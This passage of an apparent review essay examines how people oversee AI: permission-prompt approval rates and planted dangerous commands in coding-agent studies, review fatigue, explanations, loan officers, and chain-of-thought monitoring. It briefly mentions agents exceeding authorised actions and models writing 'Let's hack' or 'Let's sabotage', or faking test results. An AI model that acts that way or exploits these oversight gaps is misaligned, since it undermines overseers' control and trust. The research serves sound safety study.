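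With the revised version, 16 participants could quickly spot and interrupt faulty reasoning. They reported more control over the reasoning and a better understanding of it than with an editable plain text version. Hippo is meant for decisions that involve personal trade-offs, such as where to go on holiday, so there was often no right answer to score. Some of what users corrected would have been wrong assumptions about themselves, which they could easily recognise. Most people would find an error in a medical or legal argument much harder to spot.

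### Does anyone open the panel?

Most of these experiments showed people the reasoning and gave them some reason to read it. Fernandes and colleagues placed the trace before the answer and asked people to rate it after every question. Park and colleagues asked about errors, and Lim and colleagues asked people to locate them. Such experiments can show how a trace affects people who have it on the screen, but they provide little evidence of how often people open one when they are working and already have the answer.

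Records of real conversations offer a partial view. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one they had agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the users' replies. When an answer contained something to check, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of replies. In the other 71.3%, they carried on without visible objection.

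Users questioned answers more often than the rarity of clicks on cited sources might suggest, but the figure leaves out everyone who read an answer and never replied. The records don't show whether those people accepted the answer or checked it elsewhere. Asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a weak check. Questioning was uneven as well, and in the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of such answers.

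Some of the records Biswas and Lin studied included the model's reasoning. In the shared conversations, users asked for support less often and disputed the answer more often when the reasoning was included. The contributed conversations showed the opposite pattern. The two collections differ in their users, models and tasks, so it's hard to draw a conclusion. More importantly, the presence of reasoning in a record doesn't show that the user looked at it, and Biswas and Lin had no data on what people opened or read.

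The companies that run chatbots could measure how often users open the reasoning panel and how far they scroll. Without those figures, the closest evidence is the loan experiment, in which about 45% of people clicked to see an explanation. Those people were taking part in a study and had only a few decisions to make. Chatbot users have longer traces to read and usually less reason to read them, so the share who open the panel for a typical answer is probably well below 45%, and the share who read to the end must be even lower.

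## How people approve AI actions and decisions at work

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They produce better records of human review than chatbots do, because many of them stop before a step that could change something and wait for the programmer to answer a permission prompt. The prompt is often just the command itself, such as an instruction to run a project's tests, with a choice of yes, no or "don't ask again".

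Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Since then, new sessions on most plans have started in "auto mode", which replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. Anthropic published figures on human review to justify the change.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the approval rate for prompts at 93%, so the reported rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

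Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through by reflex, although it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If most commands are safe, the approval rate is very weak evidence of how much attention users pay. For example, if one command in 200 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command and a user who catches none will differ by only half a percentage point in their overall approval rates, and both could be close to 97%.

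Dangerous commands may well be that rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 0.8% of nearly a million actions as irreversible. The actions came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. This percentage is only a rough guide to how many are dangerous, since a user may want an irreversible action, such as an email to a customer. Claude Code also doesn't require approval to read a file, so the actions that do require it are probably riskier than average.

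### One dangerous command per session

To measure attention, researchers need to know which commands were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company, and changed the text of one permission prompt partway through each session to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm because it never ran.

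Testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the counts that Anthropic reports:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

As a second check on the classifier, the testers would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

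With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. The figure may not apply to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and someone who assumes a test machine is disposable has little reason to refuse a destructive command. Programmers would presumably be more careful on their own machines, but less careful when nobody is evaluating them.

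The testers' skills matter too, because judging a command requires understanding it. The announcement calls them professional testers, but according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the caption of the announcement's chart calls them paid developers.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether about one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven. An employer would need to choose reviewers well in the first case and change how reviewers work in the second.

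Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so readers can't calculate the testers' discrimination. It would be about 11 points if the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the same rate at which ordinary users reject all prompts.

The comparison with the classifier needs more caution than the human figure because Anthropic was testing a product it was about to make the default. In its March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what an employee had authorised. Anthropic said then that the classifier did not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and it still recommends that people review major changes to live systems themselves. Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims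 about its resistance to deliberate attacks.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. The harm was also graded by a model.

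Even if programmers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still let through more than half of them.

People review AI actions much better when bad requests are common. Wauters (2026) describes a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions about an imaginary agent's commands (*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). Yan (2026) had members of the public supervise an assistant that sometimes did more than its task required, such as buying travel insurance (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny office tasks (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*).

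| | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Browser game | 34% | about 66% |
| Everyday assistant, approval for every action | 39% | 60% |
| Office tasks, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Anthropic's testers | one per session | 13.6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap only to how rare bad requests were. The bad requests ranged from destructive commands to an unrequested phone call to an airport, which most of Yan's participants were happy to allow. Participants in the first three cases also had nothing to do but judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. Programmers at work are in the same position as the testers, and probably see dangerous commands even less often.

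### Checking over a long session

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, and fatigue is a plausible explanation, but different testers saw the dangerous command early and late. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the command or how many testers were in the late group. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, they may have been careless from the start.

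Testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts. After 50 in a row, a tester has good reason to expect another and may read it less closely without being tired. Rest would help a tired tester but would not change this expectation.

Fatigue can't be the main problem in any case, since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

Some programmers describe a similar decline in their own work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

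*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. In its hypothetical example, a reviewer who answers 300 requests has more opportunities to stop a harmful action than one who answers five, but may be clicking automatically by the time it appears. If attention is limited, the safest policy is to ask only about the riskiest actions.

Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to restore attention. Participants who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the seven that went beyond the task. In a second group, a model handled routine requests and left participants ten prompts, including all seven for actions beyond the task. This group approved 46.1% of those seven. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me", then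 approved 66.8% of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about.

Yan warns that the third group's rules determined which actions they saw, which confounds the comparison with the other groups. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the argument about limited attention may still hold over a full working day.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

A plan, written before the agent starts, describes what it intends to do. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, possibly because they read plans and ignore commands. Anthropic interprets the difference roughly that way, but plans and commands differ in at least four other ways.

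Plans are longer, so they contain more to object to. Suppose that a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single step, the same as the rejection rate for commands. If the steps are independent, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a plan of 16 is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

A user who was no more attentive to plans than to commands could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Real plans vary in length, and their steps are not independent, but length alone could explain much of the difference.

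Timing could also matter. Users see a plan just after describing the task, when it is still easy to change direction, while a permission prompt interrupts work already under way. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

Plans are also easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval screens and finds that plans and previews of edited files give users the most information, while the usual one-line command gives the least. A short command can start a long program whose effects the prompt doesn't mention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that showed the command but not what it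 would do to the files.

The fourth difference is that users may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they have found a mistake. Anthropic has no comparable breakdown of why users reject plans, but it did classify why they interrupt Claude Code while it works. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many plan rejections could likewise be part of ordinary collaboration.

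Anthropic's totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Records of how long users looked at each plan and what they changed after rejecting it would help. A better test would present the same proposal at the same moment in different forms.

In a similar study of approval prompts, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. One group saw a short description of the action, and another saw its exact details. A third also saw the original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. A fourth saw the same facts rearranged around a statement of what the action would lead to.

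| Shown in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Discrimination | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33 s |

Discrimination between safe and unsafe requests rose with each version of the prompt, so a prompt's content matters even when timing and goals stay the same. One reason is that the first two groups never saw the restriction, and some of the unsafe requests looked harmless without it. Reviewers who approved those requests were not necessarily careless, because the prompt left out information they needed.

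The advantage of stating the consequence over giving the full log is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people and the difference in unsafe approvals was compatible with no effect. Participants who saw the consequence decided faster than those who saw the full log, but took twice as long as those who saw the short description. A programmer who faces hundreds of prompts a day may be unwilling to spend that extra time.

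Even if people read plans more closely, they may not judge them independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

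Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error. But 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when asked to justify their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People can engage with the reasons for a proposal and still let the agent decide. A user who rejects one plan in three might still be letting the agent decide on the other two.

### What usage logs record

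Researchers can plant a dangerous command in a lab study, but they need logs to see how people's habits change over months of real work. One of the clearest changes is that many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt.

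Experienced users are the most likely to let the agent work without approving each action. Anthropic's earlier study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for less experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving every step.

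That is plausible, but an agent that nobody stops in advance will also need more interruptions later, however closely its user watches. The logs record interruptions but not the mistakes users missed. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit before 750 sessions, which would make those who stayed look more trusting.

Logs also don't record later checks, such as when a programmer approves an easily undone edit without reading it and then runs tests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they checked its reasoning trace, its logs or the sequence of its actions. These answers are more favourable than the approval records, as self-reports often are. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or too much information. In addition, 47.7% said they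 read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

Reviewing agents' work afterwards also takes time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produce. Many of them now use tools that monitor the agents' work instead.

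### Loan officers who overrule the AI

Outside software, people sometimes overrule an AI far more often. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. For each application, an AI system produced a report recommending approval or refusal, with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes, made the final decision and wrote down the reasons.

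The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans in the sample, but the sample includes only approved loans because privacy law prevents the company from keeping records of rejected applications. The figure is therefore not the rate at which officers overrode the AI's refusals. If the AI and the officers both turned down many other applications, officers may have followed most of the AI's refusals.

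The officers also had an incentive to overrule the AI's refusals. The company judged them partly on how many loans they approved and displayed their progress on a large screen. Frequent disagreement with an AI can come from independent judgement or from pressure to meet a target that conflicts with the AI's advice.

Chen and colleagues estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' decisions were more profitable on average, by about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced the profit in about 43% of cases. The estimates depend on assumptions about loans the company never made, for instance that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms.

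At the busiest times of day, officers' contribution to profit was lower by 0.23% of the amount lent, which is about as much as their average contribution. Chen and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue, though officers may have had less time for each case. Unlike the testers' decline, this one appeared in the quality of real decisions with money at stake.

The records also show that in 17.6% of cases, officers checked evidence by asking for documents that the AI had already processed, such as financial statements. Their contribution to profit was lower in these cases, and Chen and colleagues interpret the requests as unjustified distrust of the AI. But officers probably asked for documents when an application looked doubtful, and doubtful applications are harder to judge. The association between requests and lower profit also weakened and lost statistical significance when the analysis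 included the other influences on profit, so it is poor evidence that checking made the decisions worse.

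## Why people skip checking, and what makes them check

Checking AI advice takes time, and when the advice is usually right, most checks find nothing. Someone who approves a command without reading it may be careless, but may also have judged that a closer look isn't worth the trouble. On a simple cost-benefit account, checking pays when

chance of an error × chance that checking catches it × loss avoided > cost of checking

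Suppose that 5% of an AI system's answers are wrong, that a two-minute check catches half of the errors, and that each error caught saves an hour of repairs. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes on average. That is less than the two minutes it takes, so a person who wants to save time should skip it. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the same check saves three minutes and is worth doing. Other changes can also tip the balance:

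| | Error rate | Errors caught | Average saving | Cost of check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 50% | 1.5 min | 2 min | No |
| AI errs more often | 10% | 50% | 3 min | 2 min | Yes |
| Check is quicker | 5% | 50% | 1.5 min | 1 min | Yes |
| Errors are easier to spot | 5% | 80% | 2.4 min | 2 min | Yes |
| AI errs less often | 1% | 50% | 0.3 min | 2 min | No |

An explanation can make checking worthwhile by speeding it up or making errors easier to spot. A long, persuasive explanation may do the opposite, since it takes time to read and can make a wrong answer look right.

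Better AI makes checking less worthwhile unless the remaining errors are serious. If the error rate is 1% and a check catches half of the errors, saving an hour each time, it must take less than 18 seconds to save time overall. If each error caught saves a 40-hour week of work, a two-minute check saves an average of 12 minutes of work.

Reviewers also have less reason to check when an error mostly wastes other people's time. Suppose the error rate is 10%, and an error wastes 10 minutes of the reviewer's time and 50 minutes of colleagues' time. The check saves three minutes on average, but only half a minute of that is the reviewer's, so the reviewer has a reason to skip a check that the employer would want.

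The formula leaves out the risk that checking will lead someone to reject a correct answer, as happened with the misplaced boxes on chocolate bars. It also depends on how often the AI errs, which people usually have to guess.

### Mazes with a path to the exit

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

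The first experiment varied the size of the maze. On a 10 by 10 grid, people could easily find the exit themselves, and the highlighted path did not detectably change how often they accepted wrong suggestions. On a 50 by 50 grid, where solving the maze took much more effort than following the path, the path reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

The researchers had also expected a reduction on medium mazes (25 by 25). The estimate was in that direction but was compatible with no effect. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but their explanation provides no way to predict how hard a task must be for the reduction to appear.

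Another experiment varied how much effort the explanation took to use. Instead of a highlighted path, some participants got written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but participants had to trace each step through the maze. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

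Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the rest of the path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The true acceptance rate was clearly low, but it could still be several per cent because they made only about 45 such decisions. The design would be of little use in practice, because a system that can detect an illegal path could also avoid recommending it.

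To vary the benefit of checking, the researchers paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. Because the mazes and explanations stayed the same, this is the clearest support for the idea that people weigh up whether to check. The results on explanations more easily allow another interpretation, since a line through a wall may catch the eye of someone who isn't weighing up whether to check.

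In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their payment for an explanation. They gave up about 19 credits (just under two cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They had already tried both kinds of explanation, which may be why their choices made more sense than those of Chan's participants. Chan's participants had to estimate an explanation's value in advance, and they undervalued it.

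### Explanations that let people verify the answer

A maze is unusual because solving it is slow but checking a proposed path is quick. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares this with NP-complete problems in computer science, such as colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds a colouring, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer in a similar way.

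Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. It records whether people with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone, a result called complementary performance. In five comparisons, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and people in those studies also achieved it with just the AI's answer and its confidence.

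The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. They put the written arguments on LSAT questions among the explanations that don't let people verify the AI's answer. Yet in the more recent LSAT experiment, people who read a language model's arguments were more accurate than the AI alone. Fok and Weld accept that verifiability is a matter of degree, and some arguments may be easier to check than others. A fairer test of the theory would first measure how quickly and reliably people can recognise a wrong answer with each explanation, and then predict which explanations will help.

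The same type of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that it was Ulm. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive overall.

Most explanations can at best reveal a flaw in the AI's reasoning, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why that often fails to help. The AI may reach a wrong answer through plausible reasoning, so the reader sees no flaw. It may also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, as the chatbot that placed Miami in California did. A reader who notices the bad reasoning still doesn't know the answer and has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

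Even in a maze, some answers are harder to check than others. Suppose the AI has to name the nearest of three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing only that path wouldn't help people check the answer, but showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. They didn't test this, but it suggests why arguments for and against an answer may be more useful than an argument for it alone.

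People want AI help with many decisions that no one can verify as correct at the time. For example, no explanation can prove that a borrower will repay a loan or that a prisoner will not reoffend. Fok and Weld therefore expect explanations to be of limited use in such cases, however well they describe the model.

Their argument also implies that faithfulness matters less for a single decision. A valid path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way. Faithfulness matters more when people want to learn how a system behaves in general, such as whether it relies on age or gender.

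### Habit and fluency

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, offer a rival to the account in which people weigh up each check. They argue that people rarely think through individual recommendations and explanations, and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is and follow that view more or less automatically. An explanation can then increase reliance simply by being there, because people take it as a sign of competence. The argument draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly use fast, intuitive thinking because it takes less effort than slow, deliberate thinking.

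The cost-benefit account better explains why checking varies with the situation. In the dropout experiment, people spent longer on an explanation when the AI disagreed with them, a sign that one of the two was wrong. Doctors looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more when a card told them where to look. People also accepted no more wrong suggestions with the written maze directions than without them, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes an AI seem more competent.

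Habit and fluency better explain why people respond to features unrelated to whether the answer is right. People accepted a chatbot's answers more often when researchers had added a sentence expressing confidence. Doctors and medical students rated an AI highest when it explained itself in text, which was also when they followed its mistakes most often. If they were weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, they were misjudging how likely the text was to reveal an error.

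Some people also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal, as in Chan's loan experiment. The cost-benefit account can explain this if unwelcome knowledge counts as a cost. But the account becomes hard to refute if researchers can add a new cost for every finding, so experiments that change the costs or rewards directly are more informative.

One such experiment had a less encouraging result than the maze bonus. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* uses the term "cognitive surrender" for people's tendency to adopt an AI's answers in place of their own reasoning. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants in the third experiment could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The bonus and feedback changed people's overall performance, but a faulty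 AI still lowered their accuracy.

This result is compatible with the cost-benefit account, which predicts that rewards will reduce overreliance, but not that 20 cents will eliminate it. The experiment introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so we can't tell what either did alone. But the result suggests that modest rewards are not enough to make people catch most errors. Across the experiments, people who followed the AI more tended to trust it more, enjoy effortful thinking less and score lower on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems.

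Both accounts can be right. A person may consider whether to check the first few answers, decide it isn't worthwhile and then stop considering it. To test this, researchers could make the AI less accurate halfway through a session and give people feedback on its errors. People who weigh the effort of checking against its benefits should increase their checking sooner than people who act from habit.

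If people skip checking because it takes too much time or effort, designers should make it easier. But people who never consider checking may skip even an easy check, so designers have to interrupt their habit of not checking.

### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of prompting people to check, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. It also suggested replacements, with figures for how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

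In one forcing design, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's confidence, and others had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, and these results are for the choice of ingredient to remove:

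| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with the forcing designs also followed less of the right advice. By a rough calculation from the averages, they accepted 67% of it, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice would then have risen from about 8 points to 19. People therefore became better at telling right advice from wrong, but because the AI was right three times out of four, the good advice they rejected nearly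 offset the errors they avoided.

The results don't show that people examined the explanations more closely. Someone who never clicked the button would have made the decision alone, and someone who had to answer first might have kept that answer. Either would reduce overreliance without anyone inspecting the AI's reasons. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show which works best.

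Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings show a weaker pattern. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64), but differences in trust and willingness to use the system were often small and not statistically significant. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations: people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This could be because people dislike having to think, or because people who already trust an AI check it less.

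The researchers also examined whether the designs helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose the right ingredient to remove 29% of the time with the forcing designs, up from 8%. People who enjoy it less improved nearly as much, from 9% to 26%. The gains differed more on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. The first group improved from 2% to 11% and the second from 3% to 6%, and only the first group's gain was statistically significant.

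Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it slower or harder to rely on the AI. In the opening example, a two-minute check saves 1.5 minutes. Suppose the system makes everyone wait a minute before approving an answer. A reviewer who uses that minute to begin the check needs only one more minute to finish it, so checking becomes worthwhile for the reviewer. But the check still takes two minutes and saves only 1.5, so the forced wait makes sense only if an error does more harm than the reviewer would otherwise take into account, such as harm to a patient.

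Requiring people to answer first takes more effort, because they have to do the whole task before the AI can help. That may be worthwhile in medicine, where the intensive care doctors who had already chosen a dose stopped most of the dangerous recommendations. But it removes most of the reason for using a coding agent, and the nutrition experiments showed that it doesn't ensure people learn anything from the AI's explanation.

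### Explanations that depend on trust

A system could interrupt people only when they seem likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

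When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it predicted what they did next. They switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected its correct diagnoses 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. This fits the idea that people follow a general impression of the AI, but it also fits the cost-benefit account, since people who trust the AI will expect a check to find fewer errors.

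The researchers therefore gave participants an explanation in favour of the AI's answer only when their trust was 4 or lower. When trust was above 8, participants instead saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but the last one used Llama 3.1, a small open-weight language model, on the science questions. It had 30 people in each group, and the results below cover only cases in which the person and the model disagreed at first:

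| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Discrimination when trust was low or high | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |
| Right final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

(The discrimination figures follow from the combined rates of overreliance and underreliance that the paper reports.)

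Explanations that appeared every time were less useful. In the experiments with the simulated AI, always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and always showing counter-explanations helped less than showing them only when trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people who always see explanations also see many misleading ones and stop trusting them.

Supporting explanations may have helped partly because they came with a wait. Participants who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision, while those without explanations could decide at once. When trust was high, a forced 10-second pause after the advice appeared reduced overreliance even without an explanation, which supports Buçinca and colleagues' finding. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, but it appeared before the advice and so gave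 people no extra time to consider that advice. The message was also false, because the simulated AI was not doing any further reasoning.

Comparing only moments of low or high trust is also a problem. An explanation can change how much a person trusts the AI on later questions, so the compared moments may come from different kinds of people or follow different experiences. With 20 or 30 people in each group, a few unusual participants could noticeably affect the results.

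The method would be hard to use at work. Few people would want to rate their trust after every decision, and they often don't learn whether a decision was right until much later, if at all. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier rounds. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. A system that shows arguments for its answers only to people who doubt it could also become a tool for persuasion. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

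### Loan officers who could see the algorithm's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and colleagues, loan officers disagreed with an algorithm more selectively when they could see its reasons. The officers assessed loan applications with the algorithm, and the researchers varied how much information the officers had about the applicants and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The officers and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone.

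Asked in the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* how the researchers had encouraged disagreement, Lu described showing some evaluators the algorithm's main reasons. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when people can see a rationale. It doesn't show that telling people to be sceptical would help, although the article introduces the experiment by saying that officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations.

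Seeing the rationale made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though it did not make them disagree much more often. They rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse, which is unsurprising given that the algorithm was already very accurate.

Lu attributes the improvement to self-contradiction, the researchers' term for when the factors behind a recommendation seem inconsistent with each other. Evaluators were then more likely to disagree with the recommendation, and their disagreement was more likely to be justified. People similarly treat a conflict between an AI's text and its heat map as a warning. Looking for contradictions takes little effort because the evaluator doesn't have to solve the whole case again. But the researchers did not assign contradictions to applications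 at random. The contradictions may have occurred mostly in unusual applications, where an experienced evaluator would have spotted an error anyway.

A related field experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?*, suggests that a rationale alone is not enough. At a large Asian microloan company, evaluators did not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had only its explanations or only a large amount of information about the applicants. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm alone. The explanations seem to have prompted them to connect details they had overlooked and to correct some of the algorithm's mistakes. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because evaluators can verify a reason only if they have something to compare it with. The extra information also makes checking more work, since someone has to collect it and the evaluators have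 to read it.

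## What this means for oversight that relies on people reading model reasoning

The loan officers read an algorithm's reasons to decide whether its recommendation was right. AI developers also want someone to read a model's reasoning for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. This second task can be easier, because a loan officer needs facts about the applicant to test a reason, but a reader who sees a coding agent plan to fake test results may need no other evidence.

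### The case for reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the case for overseeing models by reading their reasoning traces, which it calls "chains of thought". Its main argument starts from the fact that a language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. To do more, it has to write intermediate results into the trace and read them back. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that takes planning, probably require many steps in sequence. Models learn from human writing, so by default people can understand what they write. Dangerous planning should therefore appear in readable text before the model acts.

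The second argument is weaker. Models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without doing so, and models that misbehaved in tests have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their traces.

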